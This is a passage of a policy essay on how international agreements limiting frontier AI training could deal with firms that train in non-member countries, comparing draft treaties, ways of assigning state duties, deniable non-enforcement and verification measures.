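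It is unclear which member of the Convention, if any, would be answerable if the company mined under an American permit. Nauru and Tonga sponsor two of its subsidiaries, but not the one applying for the permit. Canada is a member, and Article 139 makes members responsible for ensuring that companies "effectively controlled by them or their nationals" follow the rules. Read literally, that could oblige Canada to try to stop the subsidiary of a Canadian company. But in 2011 the Chamber read these duties as belonging to sponsoring states, because under the Convention nobody can mine without a sponsor. It was not asked about a company that gets permission from a non-member.

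Members can also respond through Article 137, which bars them from recognising rights to seabed minerals that anyone acquires outside the Convention's system. The Metals Company is considering existing processing plants overseas as well as new ones in the United States, so it could lose money if the countries with the overseas plants refused to recognise its rights.

A firm that wanted to avoid a limit on AI training could also look for a state outside the agreement, and would probably find one more easily than a mining company does. The Metals Company needed a government willing to claim a right to license mining in international waters, whereas any country has the right to allow computers to run on its own soil.

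### Scholarship on AI developers

Few scholars seem to have applied the rules on state responsibility to private companies that train AI abroad. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes closest in its reasoning. It accepts that human rights law places few direct obligations on companies, but argues that states have a positive duty to protect life from dangerous AI, whether public or private enterprises control its design, and that this duty requires a precautionary approach.

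A 2018 statement by the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, would help extend this argument to training abroad. The Committee said that a state must regulate activities that take place "in whole or in part" on its territory, expressly including those of companies based there, if they have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the right to life of people elsewhere. A training run that managers direct from state A would meet the territorial part of that test, but it would be much harder to show that training alone poses a direct and foreseeable threat to life.

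The Committee's views are not binding, and the treaty does not cover the countries that matter most here. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it, and neither Malaysia nor Singapore is a party. The United States is a party, but has long argued that the treaty applies only on its own territory. Indonesia, where INF Tech rents its chips, is also a party.

Other work on attribution concerns AI systems that governments use themselves. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes separate findings on which state's system carried out a cyber operation, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. It treats the decision to deploy as an act of the state under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles, so a government could not avoid responsibility by saying that the system had acted on its own. This reasoning works for a military unit, whose commander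 is part of the state, but a commercial developer's decision to start a training run in Johor would still be a private act.

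## What would an agreement limiting AI training have to say about training abroad?

General international law gives a home state no clear duty to stop its companies from training abroad, so an agreement would have to create one. Researchers have published several drafts, but their limits on training leave it unclear whether a member must stop its own companies from training in a country that has not joined. A few sentences could settle that, but it is much harder to deal with a government that accepts the duty and then quietly lets a favoured company ignore it.

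### Whose runs the drafts cover

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes the simplest ban. Each member would have to prohibit the civilian or military "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. The article doesn't specify a place or nationality, so one government could read the ban as covering its companies everywhere and another as covering only activity on its own territory.

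The ban on possession may matter more for training abroad. If a firm trained a model in Malaysia and copied the weights home, its home state would have to stop it from keeping them. If the firm left the weights in Malaysia and its staff used the model over the internet, that would break the ban on use, but officials at home would struggle to notice. Miotti also seems to have had domestic training in mind when defining a whistleblower, since the definition covers someone who reports to the state where the dangerous work is happening or to an international agency. An engineer who told Beijing about a Chinese firm's training run in Johor would not clearly fit.

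A team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has written a much longer draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve any run between 10^22 and 10^24. Each member would promise not to exceed the limit or let "any entity within its jurisdiction" exceed it.

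The first article of the MIRI draft refers to members' "borders and jurisdictions", which suggests the drafters meant jurisdiction to include nationals abroad as well as territory. But the article on where members must keep their chips uses almost the same phrase, and there it can hardly mean anything except territory. A government that wanted to do as little as possible could read the first article the same way.

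The MIRI draft is clearer about research than about training. Members may not fund, host, supervise or otherwise assist prohibited research. The commentary gives the example of a company in one state that hires someone in a second state to operate chips in a third, in which case each state must stop its own part. This closely resembles the four-state example, but the article on training has no similar list of prohibited assistance.

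*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify countries and leave the firms to each country's regulators. To be certified, a country might have to license frontier models above a threshold such as 10^24 FLOP, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre could not rent computers to an unlicensed firm.

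This system would affect a firm from a certified country that trained in an uncertified one mainly when the firm tried to sell something, because certified countries would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. The system would not cover a model that the firm kept for itself, and neither does the EU's AI Act. The scheme also leaves out AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services, as national laws often do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) gives the AI Act's exemption for purely military and security systems as the clearest case and notes similar exemptions across its sample. An agreement with the same exemption would let a defence ministry train a model of any size on rented computers abroad.

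A limit of 10^24 FLOP would also make small foreign clusters matter. If the 300 servers that four Chinese engineers rented in Kuala Lumpur each held eight H100s running at 35% of top speed, the engineers could have reached 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $1.6 million. A great many foreign data centres would therefore need watching, compared with only a handful under a limit of 10^26 FLOP.

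### Countries that stay out

Under the MIRI draft, only members could own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people at every mental task. Requests to sell AI chips to non-members would face a "presumption of denial". Non-members could still rent chips inside member states, because inspectors would monitor those chips, though members could ban this too. If a country went ahead anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres.

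Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China together to bring nearly every other country into an agreement. They may be right, but a host country that refuses might already have tens of thousands of chips. Denying it new ones would work only as the old ones wore out, which takes a few years. Until then, the coalition would have to rely on sanctions or force, and few governments would bomb a commercial data centre because one tenant might be training too large a model.

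Trager and colleagues would keep chips from uncertified countries too, and a member that stopped enforcing these trade restrictions would lose its own certificate. They admit that the departure of one key market could lead others to leave in turn. Miotti relies on members to report suspected dangerous development to the UN Security Council, where China or the United States could veto any action.

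In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers how a limit would end, assuming that China and the NATO countries have signed one like MIRI's and that some weaker states have not. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limit. Members could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, the most likely being that an outsider begins to catch up.

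Finke suggests four months' notice of withdrawal, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. That would be short, but 28% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had notice periods of four months or less. However, Finke's suggestion assumes that an outsider would have to build a data centre. A company that rents an existing cluster of 15,000 B200s could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 98 days, before the notice runs out. The right period therefore depends partly on how many chips are for rent outside the agreement.

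### Four ways to assign the duty

An agreement could require the host state, the home state, the provider's state or the supplier state to stop forbidden runs. The table shows how each option would apply in three cases where state A, the home state, has joined the agreement and state C, the host state, has not. In the first, a firm from state A rents computers in state C. In the second, the firm sets up a subsidiary there. In the third, a citizen of state A goes to work for a laboratory in state C.

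| Who has the duty | Firm from A rents in C | Firm's subsidiary in C | Citizen of A at a laboratory in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | Not covered, because C has not joined | Not covered | Not covered |
| Home state | Covered | Covered if the text includes entities that A's firms control | The citizen is covered if the text includes citizens, but the laboratory is not |
| Provider's state | Covered if the cloud company comes from a member state | The same | Covered if the laboratory rents from such a company |
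| Supplier state | Covered while the data centre needs chips from a member state | The same | The same |

Any agreement would need to put a duty on the host state, even though that duty fails every test here. If state C joined, it would have to stop all three runs, whoever was behind them. A host state's duty also covers companies from countries that stay out of the agreement. If Singapore had joined and China had not, Singapore would still have to stop Alibaba from training above the limit in Singapore, while a duty on home states would not cover Alibaba.

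Only the home state's duty applies to a firm in every country, but the home state may not know about the training run. The provider's state can help detect the run through the cloud company's records, but not in most of the known cases, where the provider was a local company in the host country. The supplier state can put pressure on a host that has refused to join the agreement, but it can't do much about chips that are already there.

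Duties on host and home states together would cover every run on a member's territory and every run by a member's firms. Adding duties for the provider's state would give the home state a source of evidence in some countries where it has no inspectors. Adding duties for the supplier state would cover some runs for which no other state has a duty, such as one by a non-member's company in a non-member's data centre. The agreement would still not cover that run if the data centre already had all the chips it needed or bought them from a non-member.

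### What double regulation costs

A firm subject to several governments' rules may need approval from more than one of them. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, a cluster of 15,000 B200s costs about $1.1 million a day. If the cluster sat idle for two weeks while a second government reviewed the same application, the delay would cost about $15 million, or roughly 15% of the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run. Each additional government that reviews the application also learns the firm's plans, which could then leak from there.

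Governments might also count training operations differently. Miotti counts 32-bit operations. Scher and colleagues count the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the raw total, so a developer can't halve its count by using 8-bit arithmetic. A run of 1.5 × 10^24 16-bit operations would exceed Scher and colleagues' limit. If officials treated two 16-bit operations as one 32-bit operation, the same run would count as 7.5 × 10^23 operations and stay within Miotti's limit.

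The usual remedy is for one state to do the checking and the others to accept the result. Trager and colleagues point to the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment and doesn't let countries repeat each other's tests. For training, the host state could issue the licence, because the machines are there, and the home state would get a copy and a few days to object. If the host state had not joined, the home state would issue the licence itself. Accepting another state's licence saves money only if that state checks properly. Otherwise developers will apply to the laxest regulator, so the home state should keep its right to object.

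### A sample clause

A clause that combined the four duties could be quite short:

> No member may carry out a training run above the limit, or allow one on its territory. Each member must forbid everyone on its territory to carry out, direct or pay for such a run, and must apply the same ban anywhere in the world to its citizens, its companies and the entities they control. It must also forbid its companies to supply chips or computing power that they know, or should know, is for such a run.

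A firm from state A that rents computers in state C breaks state A's law as soon as it trains above the limit, and so do the managers who direct the run from state A. If the cloud company is from a member state, it has to refuse the work. If it is a local company in state C, state A may learn of the run too late or not at all.

State C may say that the subsidiary is its own company, as the Netherlands and France did in 1982, and may even order it to continue the run. The words "pay for" let State A punish the parent anyway for funding the run. They also cover a firm that owns no subsidiary and hires a foreign contractor.

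A citizen who runs the foreign laboratory's training programme breaks the law by directing a forbidden run. It is less clear whether an engineer who replaces failed chips "carries out" the run. I would leave the clause ambiguous, because punishing junior staff for work that is legal where they live seems harsh, and the laboratory could replace them. Senior researchers would be harder to replace. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000 and cite a common belief that only a few hundred of them are critical. If a few dozen of those people had to stay away, a laboratory in a country without its own experts might not manage the run.

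The clause would not cover a start-up that moved its headquarters, staff and founders to state C and whose founders then became citizens there. Until they became citizens, it would still cover the founders.

The first sentence also binds the state itself, so a defence ministry could not train above the limit on rented computers abroad. But a member's only duty on private runs outside its territory is to forbid them, so it could comply by passing a law and doing nothing else.

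### A government that wants its firm to succeed

Suppose state A passes a strict law, and a company with friends in the government then trains a model at ten times the limit through a subsidiary in state C. Officials hear rumours and ask no questions. When a rival complains, they answer that state A has forbidden such runs, that the subsidiary is a foreign company, and that state C is not replying to their letters. They open an investigation and fine the parent two years later, when state A's army already has the model.

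Without proof that officials ordered the training run, it would not count as state A's own act, and state A might even appear to have met a duty of due diligence. Training abroad makes this particularly easy, because a government that doesn't want to enforce can use any real obstacle to enforcement in another country as an excuse.

Much of the theory of international agreements assumes that other states can respond to cheating. According to Dai, a political scientist, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a simple model, has dominated work on international institutions since the mid-1980s. In each round a state gains by cheating, but it loses more if its partners cheat back in later rounds. Treaty bodies help by finding out who cheated. The threat of retaliation may not deter cheating on AI training, because a single model might give one state such an advantage that later rounds hardly matter.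 Partners must also know whom to blame. In Finke's scenario, reputation is the main reason for the great powers to comply, but a government that can blame a private company risks little of its reputation.

A government is harder to deter if it can deny having allowed a training run abroad. Suppose, for illustration, that rivals have a 50% chance of discovering the run and, if they do, a 40% chance of proving that the government allowed it. The government then faces a 20% chance of punishment, so the penalty would have to be more than five times the gain to deter it. No treaty has a penalty that large when the gain might decide a war.

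Before signing, a state with honest prosecutors could foresee that it would bind its own companies while other states trained through subsidiaries abroad, so it would have good reason to refuse. A state that signed anyway would be tempted to prepare its own deniable training run in case others were doing the same.

### Do states break agreements on purpose?

Other scholars think this objection misdescribes how states behave. In *On compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that states generally tend to keep their agreements, and that failures usually come from unclear wording, a lack of capacity, or social and economic changes that take time. They recommended clearer rules, openness and practical help, and saw little use for sanctions. Even Hans Morgenthau, a founder of modern realism, accepted that states comply with international law fairly widely, as Simmons notes in a review of the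 field.

In 1996 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states' good record of complying with agreements proves little, because states mostly sign agreements that require little of them. An agreement should be judged by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. The more it requires, the more a state gains by cheating, and the stronger the punishment must be to deter cheating.

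Every state would comply with a training limit of 10^30 FLOP, which is far beyond any known run, and nothing would change. Leading models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by 2025, so a limit at that level would require developers to give up most of what they are trying to do. The good compliance record of ordinary treaties is very weak evidence of whether states would keep to the 10^24 limit.

Chayes and Chayes held that nobody can verify by counting how well states comply in general, and that "states usually comply" and "states cheat when it pays" are both assumptions. The choice between them therefore has to rest on the particular case. I think Downs and his colleagues are right about the home states of frontier developers, mainly the United States and China, which would gain a lot from a breach. Chayes and Chayes are closer to the truth about many host states. In Malaysia, for example, help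 with tracking chip imports would probably do more good than sanctions.

Chayes and Chayes would also judge a treaty by whether compliance reaches an acceptable level given the interests at stake. A few breaches of a pollution or tariff treaty may be acceptable, but even one breach of a limit on frontier training might not be.

### Duties that other states can check

One reply to the realist is to ask questions that outsiders can answer, instead of asking whether a government tried hard enough. Treaties on oil pollution changed in this way. For years they limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone was watching. Later rules required large new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell found that nearly all tankers complied with the equipment rules, partly because inspectors in any port could see the tanks and detain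 a ship without them.

For training abroad, the equivalent would be to require a licence for every lease of foreign computers above a threshold set far below the limit on training. Each home state would enter its licences in a common register, report runs before they began and publish its penalties. Other members could compare the register with chip sales and providers' records. If everyone in the industry knew that a company had leased 36,000 chips in Malaysia and its home state had issued no licence, the state would have to explain why, whether or not the company had broken the limit.

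The MIRI draft has strict duties of this kind, but for computers on members' own territory. Members must list every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days and update the list every 90 days. That threshold is about 47 times lower than the one in the American remote access rule. Members must also admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but each such inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Both would also run their own intelligence efforts.

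### Answering for the firm's breach

Members could also agree that a home state is responsible for any forbidden training run its companies carry out, even if the state did its best to prevent the run, much as many lawyers think a state is responsible for its companies' activities in space. In the invented example, rivals would no longer have to prove that the government was involved, so the chance of punishment would rise from 20% to 50%. A penalty of a little over twice the gain would then be enough to deter a violation.

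The drawback is that an honest state would sometimes be held responsible for a company that deceived it, and governments might refuse to sign for that reason. A compromise would be to presume that the home state is at fault unless it can show what it did to prevent the run. This seems fair because the home state holds most of the evidence.

A fine is probably the wrong penalty, because a state that had gained a decisive advantage from a model would willingly pay it. It would be better to remove the advantage by requiring the home state to have the weights deleted and to keep its own agencies from using the model. Miotti's ban on possession and use would do some of this. A copy might survive, but an army that had to hide it from its allies, its suppliers and most of its own staff would get less use out of it.

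### Control at the chip supplier

Controlling the supply of chips doesn't depend on the home state's good faith. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. An agreement could therefore control the supply through very few companies.

Such control is slow, and it also moves the realist's problem to the supplier. The United States would have much more reason to cut off Chinese developers than its own, so China would not accept American control of the supply as a neutral safeguard. Under the MIRI draft, an international body would approve and track all sales of AI chips, and the United States and China would both have to agree to sales of chip-making equipment. Finke mentions a stronger idea, in which members hold the keys to one another's AI hardware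 so that each can halt the others' development, but assumes it won't be available.

### Telling "cannot" from "will not"

Even with all these measures, a government may claim that it was unable to act. To judge that claim, other members would need facts they could observe from outside.

| What others can observe | A state that cannot act | A state that will not |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to an offer of inspectors, money or records | Accepts | Refuses, or negotiates until the run is over |
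| Its powers in matters it cares about | Weak there too | Strong, with frozen assets, travel bans and cancelled deals |
| Reaction to a warning that names the firm and the site | Uses the powers it has within days | Keeps asking for more proof |
| Behaviour in the following year | Fills the gap in its law or staff | Leaves the gap open |
| What happens to the model | Its agencies stay away from it | Its agencies buy or use it |

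Offering help is the most revealing test of whether a state is unable or unwilling to monitor firms, because a state that is unable loses very little by accepting. Trager and colleagues suggest that the international organisation they propose could monitor firms directly for states that want it to. A government that declined this help and then said it had no inspectors would not be very convincing. A state may have honest reasons to refuse, such as military work in the same building or fear that inspectors will steal trade secrets, so the offer should include inspectors from a neutral country.

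A state's record in other fields is most useful for judging a large power's claim that it could not act. Beijing took about four months to order Meta and Manus to cancel their deal, and in 1982 Washington cut off Dresser's French subsidiary within a day. Neither government could plausibly make that claim about a developer whose managers live in its own capital. Malaysia could plausibly say it was unable to act, at least until its planned disclosure rules for data centres take effect. If it then failed to collect or read the reports, its ignorance would begin to look deliberate.

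Most of these facts emerge too slowly to stop a run already under way. Only the reply to an offer of help and the reaction to a warning emerge within weeks, so an agreement would need deadlines for both. Under the MIRI draft, a member that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. That is quick enough for a 98-day run, but five days would use up more than a third of a two-week run like the one the four engineers could have carried out in Kuala Lumpur.
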